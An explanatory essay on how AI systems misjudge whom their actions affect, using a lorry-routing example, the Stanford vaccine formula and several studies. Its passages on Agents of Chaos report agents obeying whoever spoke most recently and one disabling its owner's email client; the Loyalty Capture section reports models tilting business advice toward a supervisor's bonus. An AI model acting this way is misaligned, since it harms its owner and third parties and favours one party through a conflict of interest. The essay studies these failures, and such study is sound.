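# How AI systems misjudge who is affected by their actions and what those people value

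## What a stakeholder model contains and where it can go wrong

An AI system's stakeholder model is its picture, however crude, of whom its actions affect, what those people value and what it owes them. Systems that plan deliveries, help doctors write up their notes or, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision rely on such a model because most of their decisions affect more people than the one who asked for them. An engineer can write one out as a table of parties and scores. In a large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, it exists only in the way the outputs favour some interests over others. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week study of AI agents with live email and chat accounts, lists a grounded stakeholder model among the foundations that current agents lack.

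The subject belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) traces the alignment problem to a gap between the reward function a designer specifies, which scores every situation and action, and what the designer, the user and anyone else affected by the system actually value. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observed that most technical work dealt with one person and one agent, a setting in which the question of who else has something at stake never comes up.

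### Stakeholders, principals and third parties

A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not that person uses the system or has heard of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that helps physicians take clinical notes. The model affects patients, who never use it, as well as families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators. MIT's *Affected Stakeholder*, an entry in a catalogue of actors around AI, uses a narrower definition that covers only people whom AI decisions affect indirectly. The broader definition also includes direct users, whom a system can misjudge just as easily.

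A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it follows. A third party is any other stakeholder. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, makes much the same distinction. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude gives weight to their instructions, but considers only the interests of third parties. When Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other speaker is a third party. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

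A principal who notices that a system has misunderstood her can correct it with a new instruction. Third parties can't give the system instructions, so its mistakes about them can last much longer.

We also need to distinguish people's preferences from their values. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person states or shows in a choice. A value is what a person considers important on reflection. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite a working definition of values from the design scholars Friedman and Hendry, "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics. Preferences and values can conflict. For example, a shopkeeper who picks the earliest delivery slot every morning may believe on reflection that her neighbours' sleep matters more than an early delivery.

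According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), alignment strategies tend to overlook this and treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that it is hard to distinguish values from other signals using preference orderings and utility functions. For example, the shopkeeper's bookings look the same in the data whether the reason for them was habit, haste or conviction.

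### Where the picture comes from

Much of what current language models learn about human wants comes from preference data, which are records of people's choices or ratings, typically judgements of which of two model answers is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to turn these judgements into a score, usually using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of choosing one option over another to the difference in their utility. They then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

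The people represented in RLHF data are mostly annotators. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators' judgements supply the "human preferences" that guide alignment, while project managers and clients often decide which values take priority. Someone who lives beside a busy road is considered only if an annotator, or the person who writes the annotator's guidelines, happens to think of her. A model can also learn about stakeholders from written documents. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role in training, and such a document can mention third parties whom no annotator represents.

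### The decision as a weighted sum

A simple formula helps to locate the errors. Let utility be a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a person. A system that chooses for several parties can then score each option x as follows:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of option x for party i, wᵢ is the weight given to that utility, and n is the number of affected parties. The system computes W for every option and chooses the one with the highest total. Few deployed systems run this sum explicitly, but the formula shows what information a system needs to choose on behalf of others, and that information can be wrong in four places.

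A stakeholder model starts with a list of affected parties. If the system omits someone, that person's interests don't count in its total. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such gaps are normal by comparing reward functions with contracts, which are also almost always incomplete. Designers may fail to think of a circumstance, or they may leave it out deliberately because covering every case takes too much effort, no known technique can implement the missing term, or they expect to fill it in later with better information. Contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the missing terms, so a human dispatcher needs no clause about sleeping residents. A reward function lacks this support unless someone builds it in. Stańczak and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to language models and argue that current alignment methods often lead to misspecified objectives.

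The system can also get the utilities wrong by misstating what a party values or how strongly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that utilities neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. It proposes instead that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social role, which all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on. This is somewhat similar to contractualism, a family of moral theories based on principles everyone could accept. Anyone who shares the objection can still use the formula as a checklist, since negotiated standards also depend on knowing who has a stake and what matters to them.

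Pooling involves choosing how much weight each person's utility gets and whether to add utilities together at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on welfare economics to argue that people's assessments of their own utility are never enough by themselves to produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so somebody has to make collective judgements about which values to pursue. Pooling causes problems when nobody notices it is happening. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that personalise services for several parties at once, notes that RLHF tends to treat disagreement among evaluators as noise, which makes a minority's settled objection look like measurement error.

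Finally, a utility describes what a stakeholder values at a particular time. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) sets out a formal model of an AI manager for mixed teams of people and AI agents. The model can include a stakeholder's preferences in the changing state of the world, so that they may differ from one step to the next. By contrast, *Fair Agents* finds that recent methods for writing stakeholders' objectives into agents' prompts treat values as static policies that someone can state cleanly once.

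### A lorry route

Suppose a system must choose between two lorry routes through a town. Shops gain 6 from route A and 4 from route B. Drivers gain 5 from route A and 4 from route B. A care home on route A loses 8 if the lorries go that way and 1 if they take route B. Every weight is 1 unless the table gives another figure.

| Stakeholder model | Care home's term, A | Care home's term, B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
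|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | −8 | −1 | 3 | 7 | B |
| Care home missing | none | none | 11 | 8 | A |
| Care home listed, loss from A put at 2 | −2 | −1 | 9 | 7 | A |
| Correct losses, weight of one quarter | −2 | −0.25 | 9 | 7.75 | A |

The second row shows an incomplete model, which leaves out an affected party or something the party values. The third shows an inaccurate model, which includes the party but misstates what it values or how much. Either error routes the lorries past the care home, which yields 4 fewer units of total utility than route B.

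Only differences between the routes affect the choice. Shops and drivers together favour A by 3, while the care home favours B by 7. The system chooses the wrong route whenever it estimates the care home's preference for B at less than 3, and leaving the home out amounts to an estimate of zero. A moderate error can be harmless. If the system puts the home's loss from A at 5 instead of 8, B still wins, 7 to 6. But an auditor who checks only whether the care home is on the list will pass the model in the third row.

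Outdated data can cause the same mistake. If the town collected its data before the care home opened, the second row was complete and A was the right answer at the time, but the system is wrong to rely on that data now that the home is open.

### Ignorance and disregard

Some wrong choices come from bad forecasts rather than mistakes about what people value. Say the system has an accurate record of how badly the residents take noise at night, but wrongly forecasts that a wall will block most of it. The forecast brings the loss from A down to 2, so A wins 9 to 7. Fixing this would take a better acoustic model rather than more interviews with the residents. Christiano (2018) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* for a human assistant, who may fail to foresee a side effect, or may foresee it and not realise that the employer minds.

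A town council that knows the care home's losses in full might deliberately give them a quarter of the weight it gives anyone else's, as in the last row of the table. People could call that decision unjust, but it rests on no factual mistake, so a survey would not correct it. Weights that arise by accident are errors of knowledge, for instance when shops count for more because they answer consultations more often than care homes do.

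Another failure is disregard, in which the system represents the care home's loss correctly but chooses as though it hardly mattered, even though nobody with authority has decided to discount it. A planner whose objective counts only delivery times would behave this way even with a complete noise survey in its database.

Christiano's definition of alignment uses a closely related distinction. An AI is aligned with its operator, the person it works for, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the person wanted but was mistaken about their preference. More knowledge would make the assistant better but not more aligned. Because the definition concerns only the operator, a fully aligned system could still disregard the care home if the operator does not care about the residents either.

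A system's choices often don't show whether the cause is ignorance of what a party values or disregard for it, because the formula uses only the product of the party's weight and its utility. A system that gives the care home full weight but understates all its losses by a factor of four computes the same total for every route as one that has the exact losses but gives them a weight of one quarter. The two always make the same choices, so no record of those choices can distinguish them.

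A better test is an experiment that gives both systems a reliable report of the care home's true losses. The first should correct its figures and switch to B, while the second, which already had the correct figures, stays with A. But a system might discount the report because its source looks doubtful, or switch because it reads the report as a supervisor's hint about which answer is welcome. Disregard can also cause ignorance, when a system never looks for information about people who carry little weight in its objective. But a failure to ask is weak evidence of disregard. On Christiano's account, even an aligned assistant has to guess whether a question is worth the interruption, and it can guess wrong.

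Words like "ignorant" and "indifferent" fit AI systems awkwardly. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply "motive" or "intention" to an AI system, and warns against simply inferring its motives from the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally try to maximise it. *Agents of Chaos* reviews tests in which language models such as GPT-4, now well behind the frontier, scored near the maximum on simple questions about what other people believe but then frequently failed to use that knowledge in later decisions. Neither word works very well for a system that can describe the care home's problem when asked and still plan the route as if it had no such information.

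### Objectives, information and principals

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) offers a broader way to sort these failures. He applies the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what can go wrong when one party delegates a task to another with different aims or better information. He argues that AI misalignment can arise along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures the real goal. The information axis concerns how far people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose goals count when people want different things.

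LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the software relies on past arrests. Arrest records measure police activity more accurately than crime. Heavily policed areas record more arrests, which draw more patrols and lead to still more arrests. The communities that bear the consequences have the least access to the model and the least chance of correcting it. The example involves all three axes, which LaCroix says can be analyzed separately but are not independent in practice. Bringing in more stakeholders, for instance, can make a good objective harder to specify.

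He uses "principal" more broadly than Anthropic does, to include people whom a system merely affects. The care home would be a principal in his sense and a third party in Anthropic's. The narrower usage makes it easier to remember that the care home cannot tell the route planner anything.

LaCroix's axes correspond only partly to the weighted sum. Wrong utilities belong on the objectives axis, and the list of parties and their weights belong on the principals axis. His information axis mainly covers what people cannot see of the system, whereas a faulty stakeholder model concerns what the system has failed to capture about people. The two problems make each other worse, since residents who cannot inspect the planner cannot discover that it left them out. LaCroix has no separate axis for time, but he warns that any solution that assumes fixed objectives and a fixed set of principals will eventually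 fail.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a governance problem, which institutions must manage over time and engineering alone cannot solve. He adds a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. His argument is conceptual; he offers the hypothesis as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it with examples such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, which had a narrow target and few direct stakeholders. His case for governance is most convincing for the weights, because no measurement can determine how much the sleep of a care home's residents should count against a shop's deliveries. It is less convincing for the list and the utilities, where a current map and a log of noise complaints would have helped a great deal, though the organisational incentives he stresses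 affect whether anyone keeps such a log.

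## How affected people are left out

Affected people are usually left out of a stakeholder model without anyone deciding to exclude them. A designer may overlook them when listing who is affected, the developer may collect feedback only from other people, or the finished system may act on information that doesn't include them.

### How a party drops out

A designer usually starts with the client who pays for the system, and the client identifies the people who will use it. Even thorough interviews with both can miss the person with the most to lose. When a police force buys face recognition software, for example, the force is the client and its officers are the users, but a passer-by whom the software wrongly matches to a suspect is neither. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) cite wrongful matches that led to arrest, prosecution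 and even prison. They observe that the people an AI system will affect have little or no say in how developers build it.

Feedback could bring the missing party back, but it comes from annotators and users. Users can give a bad answer a low rating, while a person whom the answer harms at second hand will probably never see it. Take the lorry planner again. Shops and drivers together prefer route A by 3 units, but the care home's losses make route B better overall by 4. Suppose the raters who compare the two routes think only about shops and drivers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater picks A is

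P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95

Raters who also counted the care home would pick A with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 0.02. A developer who collects a million comparisons instead of a thousand will estimate the 0.95 more precisely, but the estimate will get no closer to 0.02. Worse, the raters' near-unanimity will look to the developer like a sign of good data.

A deployed language model works from its context, the text available to it when it produces an answer. This includes instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of any tools it has called. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives examples of people who barely appear in that context. A coding agent may alter a colleague's work in a shared code repository, and a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel. The colleague or passenger may appear only as a name in a file, with nothing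 to indicate what they would lose from the change.

An omission at one stage tends to carry over to the next, since raters judge the outputs that designers thought to collect. But unlike a fixed formula, which can't add a missing term for the care home, a language model has learned from a great deal of text about care homes and noisy roads. It may therefore raise the residents' interests even if no designer, rater or user has mentioned them.

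### Who belongs on the list

Batya Friedman and others began developing value-sensitive design, an approach to building technology around human values, in the 1990s. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't interact with it but are affected by it. Almost any effect is enough to make someone an indirect stakeholder.

Ziems and colleagues use the same division. They concede that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable and that there is no formula for choosing which to prioritise. They suggest that designers consider who has little representation in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm, immediately or later, and who might benefit in unintended ways. Their list also includes people whose online writing became training data, often without their knowledge. For a large language model, that could be a substantial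 share of everyone who has ever posted online.

Management researchers have a stricter test. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, argued that managers give a party more attention the more of three attributes they see in it. Power is the ability to make the organisation do something it otherwise wouldn't. Legitimacy means that the party's claim seems proper by the norms of society. Urgency means that the claim is time-sensitive and matters greatly to the party making it. A party with all three gets immediate attention, and a party with none doesn't count as a stakeholder. Here is how the test might work for the lorry planner:

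| Party | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Likely attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that threaten to change carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
| Drivers who can live with either route | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Care home that has complained | No | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Care home that has not heard of the plan | No | Yes | None that the planner can see | Low |

The last two rows describe the same residents with the same losses and differ only in whether the residents have complained. Even after complaining, they need a powerful ally, as Mitchell, Agle and Wood recognised. One of their examples was the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, where local residents and wildlife had urgent and legitimate claims but depended on the state government and the courts to press those claims.

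The theory was meant to explain whom managers notice, and it does this quite well. It is a poor rule for deciding whom a system should consider, because people with little power often have no way to make a claim, and people unaware of a decision have no reason to make one. A designer who ranks parties by power and urgency will therefore tend to leave out the people least able to correct the mistake.

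Later work on AI projects added harm as a fourth attribute, which includes people who have no power and have made no claim. To find that harm, the lorry company would need to trace each route on a map and check what is beside it, instead of waiting for letters. It would also need a threshold for how much harm counts, because almost every decision makes someone slightly worse off. A café that loses two customers to a better-stocked rival has been harmed in a sense, but few people would give it a say in lorry routes.

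In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) explained why measurement can't settle whose views count. Some researchers want to build AI that follows the combined views of society. Baum pointed out that its designers must first decide whose views to include, which he called the question of standing. They must also decide how to measure and combine those views. They can't leave standing to the AI, because an AI that sets out to learn what people want must already know which people to study. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to decide who may vote.

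Whether future generations or animals have moral standing is a hard question, but hardly anyone who heard about the care home residents would deny that their sleep matters. Leaving them out is an ordinary mistake that a better search for affected people could fix.

### The Stanford vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California received its first COVID-19 vaccines and used a formula to decide which staff should get them first. ProPublica reported that only seven of the first 5,000 vaccines were designated for medical residents (Chen, 2020). Residents are qualified doctors training in a specialty, and many of Stanford's were treating COVID patients. Stanford had about 1,300 residents, so roughly one in 190 was included in the first round.

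In MIT Technology Review's *This Is the Stanford Vaccine Algorithm That Left Out Frontline Doctors*, Guo and Hao (2020) found that the algorithm was a simple set of scoring rules with no machine learning, although Stanford's managers had blamed a complex algorithm for the omission. The rules gave employees points based on their age, their job and the state health department's guidelines.

The age points favoured the oldest and youngest staff, while most residents fall in between. The job points counted most, and they depended on how common COVID was among people in the same role and department. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter and lost the points that came with one. The infection figures included staff who had caught the virus anywhere, even at home, and did not measure contact with infected patients. The state guidelines put residents in the top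 tier, but evidently this wasn't enough to offset these disadvantages.

Neither report breaks down the residents' scores, so we don't know how many points they lost because of each input. The missing location looks like the most important cause, because it affected the largest part of the score and applied to residents as a group. Age alone can't explain the result, since many other staff were also in the middle of the age range.

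The residents were on Stanford's payroll, so checking that every member of staff had a score would have revealed nothing wrong. The formula left out how much time they spent near infected patients, which mattered most. In terms of the weighted sum, the residents were included, but part of their utility was missing. Sorting the first 5,000 names by job would have exposed the problem, because only seven were residents.

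The residents protested at the hospital, and Stanford apologised and promised to change the plan. The residents could protest because they knew about the decision, worked in the building and had journalists' attention. Most people overlooked by an automated decision have none of these advantages.

### Agents that answer to the latest speaker

Stanford's formula at least had a fixed list of people, whereas AI agents often have to work out who matters as they go along. *Agents of Chaos* studied six such agents in early 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had email and chat accounts, its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, and an owner who had set it up and held authority over it. Twenty AI researchers exchanged messages with the agents, sometimes cooperating with them and sometimes trying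 to find their weaknesses.

According to the study, the agents lacked a stakeholder model and so tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently or most recently. This resembles Mitchell, Agle and Wood's urgency attribute, but the agents applied it by accident and with little regard for legitimacy. In one case, an agent trying to protect a secret disabled its own email client. This harmed its owner, and the agent had not properly checked whether the information was gone.

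A study like this can show that a failure happens, but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, needed only one counterexample, and tested agents whose software was itself unreliable. The diagnosis is an interpretation of eleven case studies rather than a measurement of anything inside the models.

The study sorts people into owners, providers (the companies that supply the models) and non-owners, whom it defines as people who interact with an agent without having authority over it. Someone who never writes to the agent is in none of these groups. The study is therefore much better evidence of how agents rank the people who write to them than of how they treat everyone else.

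### What developers tell their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions from anyone who isn't a principal (a party whose instructions it is expected to follow) as information. If a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should take into account that the request is there, but has no duty to carry it out. The constitution's standards for professional conduct also include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

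OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a chain of command. By default, it gives no authority to quoted text or tool outputs, where a third party's words would usually appear. It protects third parties mainly by limiting what those in the chain can request, such as private information about other people. It also asks models to control and communicate the side effects of their actions.

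These rules address the weakness that *Agents of Chaos* found, because they tell a model not to take orders from just anyone who speaks to it. They do less for absent people. A rule against harming third parties helps the care home only if the model knows the care home exists, and neither document gives a procedure for identifying people the conversation never mentions. In Anthropic's examples of a negotiation and a translation, the third party is already present.

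### Recognition without a way to object

Someone whom an agent overlooks could still get the mistake corrected if they found out about it and had somewhere to complain. Shi and DiFranzo looked for signs of such arrangements in 63 public documents about systems that take actions: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly each document described a range of functions. Four of these bear on affected people:

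| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Undoing or repairing an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Nearly half of the documents clearly recognised effects on third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and get a review. That document discussed in general how to design AI that people can contest, and did not describe a working agent.

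Shi and DiFranzo report that documents could acknowledge an agent's effects on customers or coworkers without saying how those people would find out, though they did not count notices to affected people separately. A coworker might see that a record had changed without knowing that an agent had changed it, so she wouldn't know there was anything to contest. Shi and DiFranzo think an affected person may need to know only which action involved her, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to ask for a correction.

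Agents' records mostly help developers find faults, and the people affected usually can't see them, so more logging alone would not stop those people from being left out. Detailed logs can also expose their private information, so Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience a limited view of a shared record.

These counts need some caution because one person coded the sources, with no second coder to check the work, and the documents include only what developers chose to publish. A company may have a complaints process that its engineering notes leave out. Many of the research papers also had other aims, and nobody expects a paper about a coding benchmark to include an appeals procedure. None of the 46 papers clearly described one, but neither did 16 of the 17 other sources, which include documents where a reader might reasonably look for one. The sample also favoured sources that describe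 their systems in detail, so vague sources probably don't exaggerate the gap.

### Asking the model to list who is affected

A simple remedy is to have a language model list the affected parties before it decides. *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, in which the model is prompted to identify the stakeholders and examine the main character's motives. The model then imagines the consequences for each stakeholder, puts itself in each one's place, estimates the best and worst outcomes, and summarises the results before giving a verdict.

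Sel and colleagues tested this method on 400 questions from Moral Scenarios, part of a widely used set of exams for language models. Compared with simply asking for an answer, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 42% to 71% and GPT-4's from 78% to 86%. These models are now several generations old. A more serious limitation is that the questions don't measure whether a model notices who is affected. Each one describes two short, unrelated scenes and asks whether the main character in each did something wrong, and the model gets credit only for the right verdict. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, the largest gains came from imagining oneself as each stakeholder and from assessing risks, rather than from listing the stakeholders.

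Their mathematics also takes a complete list for granted. They model a decision as a choice of the action with the highest expected total, where the total combines the utilities of all stakeholders across many imagined futures. One theorem limits how far the model's estimate of that total can be from the truth. If the model samples k futures, then for any margin t

P(error ≥ M·D + t) ≤ σ² / (k·t²)

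Here M is the largest size the total can reach, D measures how far the model's imagined futures differ from the real range of possibilities, and σ² is the variance of the total. Sampling more futures shrinks the right-hand side, and a more capable model should have a smaller D. But the theorem assumes that the total already represents what the designers want to maximise, which requires it to include the right people with the right utilities. Sel and colleagues consider this assumption fairly weak because judging a detailed scenario should be easy, but it is very strong when affected people have been omitted. If a planner leaves out the care home, sampling a million futures could give it a very accurate estimate of the wrong total.

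In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) wrote a prompt that tells a model to reason in five parts. The model describes the protagonist, lists the stakeholders and what each has at stake, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, says what remains uncertain, and only then commits to a decision. They tried the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and used other language models to count the parties each answer named.

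"Stakeholder collapse" is reasoning that names at most one party. Models asked only to think step by step did this in 15% to 31% of answers, depending on the model. With the five-part prompt, they did it in about 1% of answers or fewer.

Most of that improvement doesn't require their five-part prompt. Its answers were often five to seven times as long as the ordinary ones, so Cooper and Velásquez also tested a prompt that asked for detailed thinking from every relevant perspective and allowed a similar length. Collapse fell to between 0% and 3%. The five-part prompt still led three of the four models to name more parties than the detailed-thinking prompt did. The stakeholder instruction seems to help models name more parties, since removing it from the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that number while barely changing the other measures.

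An answer can name more people without finding the right ones. In one dilemma, a project manager has a crucial team member who falls seriously ill. The ordinary answer named one party, the team member. The five-part answer named six: the manager, the sick colleague, the rest of the team, a sponsor in the leadership, the customers and compliance. Some of these people may well have a stake, but there is no independent list of affected parties to check them against. People the dilemma mentions, people the model correctly infers and people it makes up all count equally, so a model could name six parties and still miss the one who stands to lose most.

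The number of stakeholders counted in an answer also depends on which model is judging. Cooper and Velásquez used an automatic procedure to improve their prompt and rewarded it for getting answers to name at least four stakeholders. On some of the resulting answers, one judge model counted an average of 0.8 more stakeholders than another. The judges generally agreed quite well on the number, but their agreement can't show that an answer named everyone affected.

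The scoring instructions in *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), a study of AI business advice, include a narrower count of how many of five groups an explanation mentions: shareholders, employees, customers, competitors and future investors. A fixed list makes scoring easier, and a model can get credit for a group that the documents didn't mention. But it gets no credit for adding a sixth group, such as people who live near the company's chemical plant. So and Imas don't report a result for this count.

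So none of these three scores measures whether models reliably find people whom the text leaves out. To test that properly, researchers would need to start with situations where they already knew who was affected, perhaps from public records or interviews, and remove some of those people from the description. They would then add points for each missing person the model found and subtract points for any it invented.

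So and Imas tested whether a reminder about stakeholders changes a model's advice. They asked eight models to recommend how much a fictional manufacturer should spend on projects with long-term benefits. In some versions, cutting the spending would help the chief executive reach a profit target and earn a $250,000 bonus. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the project's budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). A follow-up with four models gave clearer evidence of favouritism. The bonus increased the recommended cuts by 12.2 percentage points when it went to the model's supervisor, but by only 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

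They then added a sentence telling models to consider all stakeholders, including shareholders, employees and customers, not just their supervisor. In the three available models that had originally responded to the bonus, this reduced the bonus's effect by about 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change. A different addition, which identified the bonus as a conflict of interest and said it must not influence the advice, cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9 across four models, a reduction of 81%. So and Imas collected the data for the comparison months earlier, so changes in the models might account for part of the difference.

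The general reminder probably failed because it added employees and customers to the list of people to consider but still let the models count the chief executive's bonus. The explicit warning told them to give the bonus no weight. Omissions from the list weren't the main problem, since the models already had instructions to consider long-term value for shareholders and often mentioned it before recommending the cut.

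## What happens when a system optimises for an incomplete list

A system can leave someone off its list for years without doing much harm. The lorry planner that omits the care home has only two routes to choose from, and its mistake lowers total utility by 4 units. Suppose the company replaces it with a planner that also sets delivery hours, speeds and the number of lorries. The new planner searches thousands of schedules for the one that most helps shops and drivers, and the schedule it picks may well send heavy lorries past the home at four in the morning. With the same incomplete list, a more powerful search is more likely to find options that do serious harm to those left off it.

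### A model of incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) used a simple model to work out when such an omission becomes harmful. In the model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. She cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The robot has a proxy objective, a goal that stands in for everything she cares about but covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

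The attributes compete for a limited resource. A constraint function C represents this limit. C rises with each attribute, and the world can only be in states where C is zero or less. Once C reaches zero, the resource has run out, and raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, bₖ.

The first theorem applies when the proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on one that the proxy covers. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

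This may be harmless if the floors are high enough. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be of any size. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of states that are both possible, C(s) ≤ 0, and at least as good as u, U(s) ≥ u, must be compact. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy of the kind above and every omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower whenever bₖ is below B. If the world never settles, utility may recover for a while, but it keeps returning to around u or below.

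### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement.

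Suppose the system starts at about (2, 2, 6.8, 6.8) and no attribute can fall below zero. It raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

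The early transfers increase total utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on it. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, that is 0.25 for revenue and only 0.07 for diversity, so it makes sense to move resources from diversity to revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and total utility is at its maximum. After that, each transfer loses more utility than it gains, although the proxy score keeps rising.

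A weak system might never get past the second row. Its designers could measure all four attributes and correctly conclude that the system had improved things. A stronger system with the same objective would continue to the last row, so early success does not show that the list is complete. A longer list may not be enough either. If the proxy covered three of the four attributes, the system would end with those three at about 5.8 and the fourth at zero. The total would be 17.3, slightly lower than at the start.

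The loss in this example is limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. A sum of squares wouldn't work as a budget for negative levels, since a level of −3 would use as much of the resource as a level of 3. The unlimited losses in the second theorem require attributes that can keep getting worse.

### From one person's interests to several people's

All the attributes in this model belong to one principal, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Treating each attribute as a different person's welfare, with U as the total, extends their model.

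The mathematics stays the same, but the early gains seem harder to justify. A designer who loses some diversity gets something she values more in return. If the welfare of the care home's residents and their neighbours replaces diversity and well-being, and the welfare of shops and drivers replaces revenue and engagement, the residents and neighbours lose from the first step while the shops and drivers benefit. The combined welfare of those on the list, the shops and drivers, keeps rising from 4 to 14.1, so a company that hears only from them will get better and better reviews while the total falls.

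The extension works best when people share something scarce, such as road space, quiet hours or a hospital's first delivery of vaccine, but it fails when their interests align. If the lorry company buys electric lorries to save on fuel, the residents will sleep better even though the planner's objective doesn't include them. Such cases fall outside the model, which rests on the assumption that every improvement uses up some of the resource.

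The outcome also depends on whether the law limits how badly a system can treat people. If the law guaranteed the two omitted parties a level of at least 4, the system would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), and the total of 19.7 would be better than at the start. But the first theorem would still apply, so the system would push the residents down to the legal minimum. They would also have no protection against harms that lawmakers hadn't thought of.

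### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026). They studied objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about, and asked how much information about a designer's preferences such an objective needs to be safe.

Their definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or about its designer's wishes, and it will probably just fall over. The best average result that such an ignorant system can get is the "contemporary value". A highly capable robot with a randomly chosen goal is much more dangerous, because it knows how to rearrange the world to suit that goal. The best average result from optimising an unrelated goal is the "primordial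 value", V̄. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between the two. To stay at or above the threshold, the objective must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

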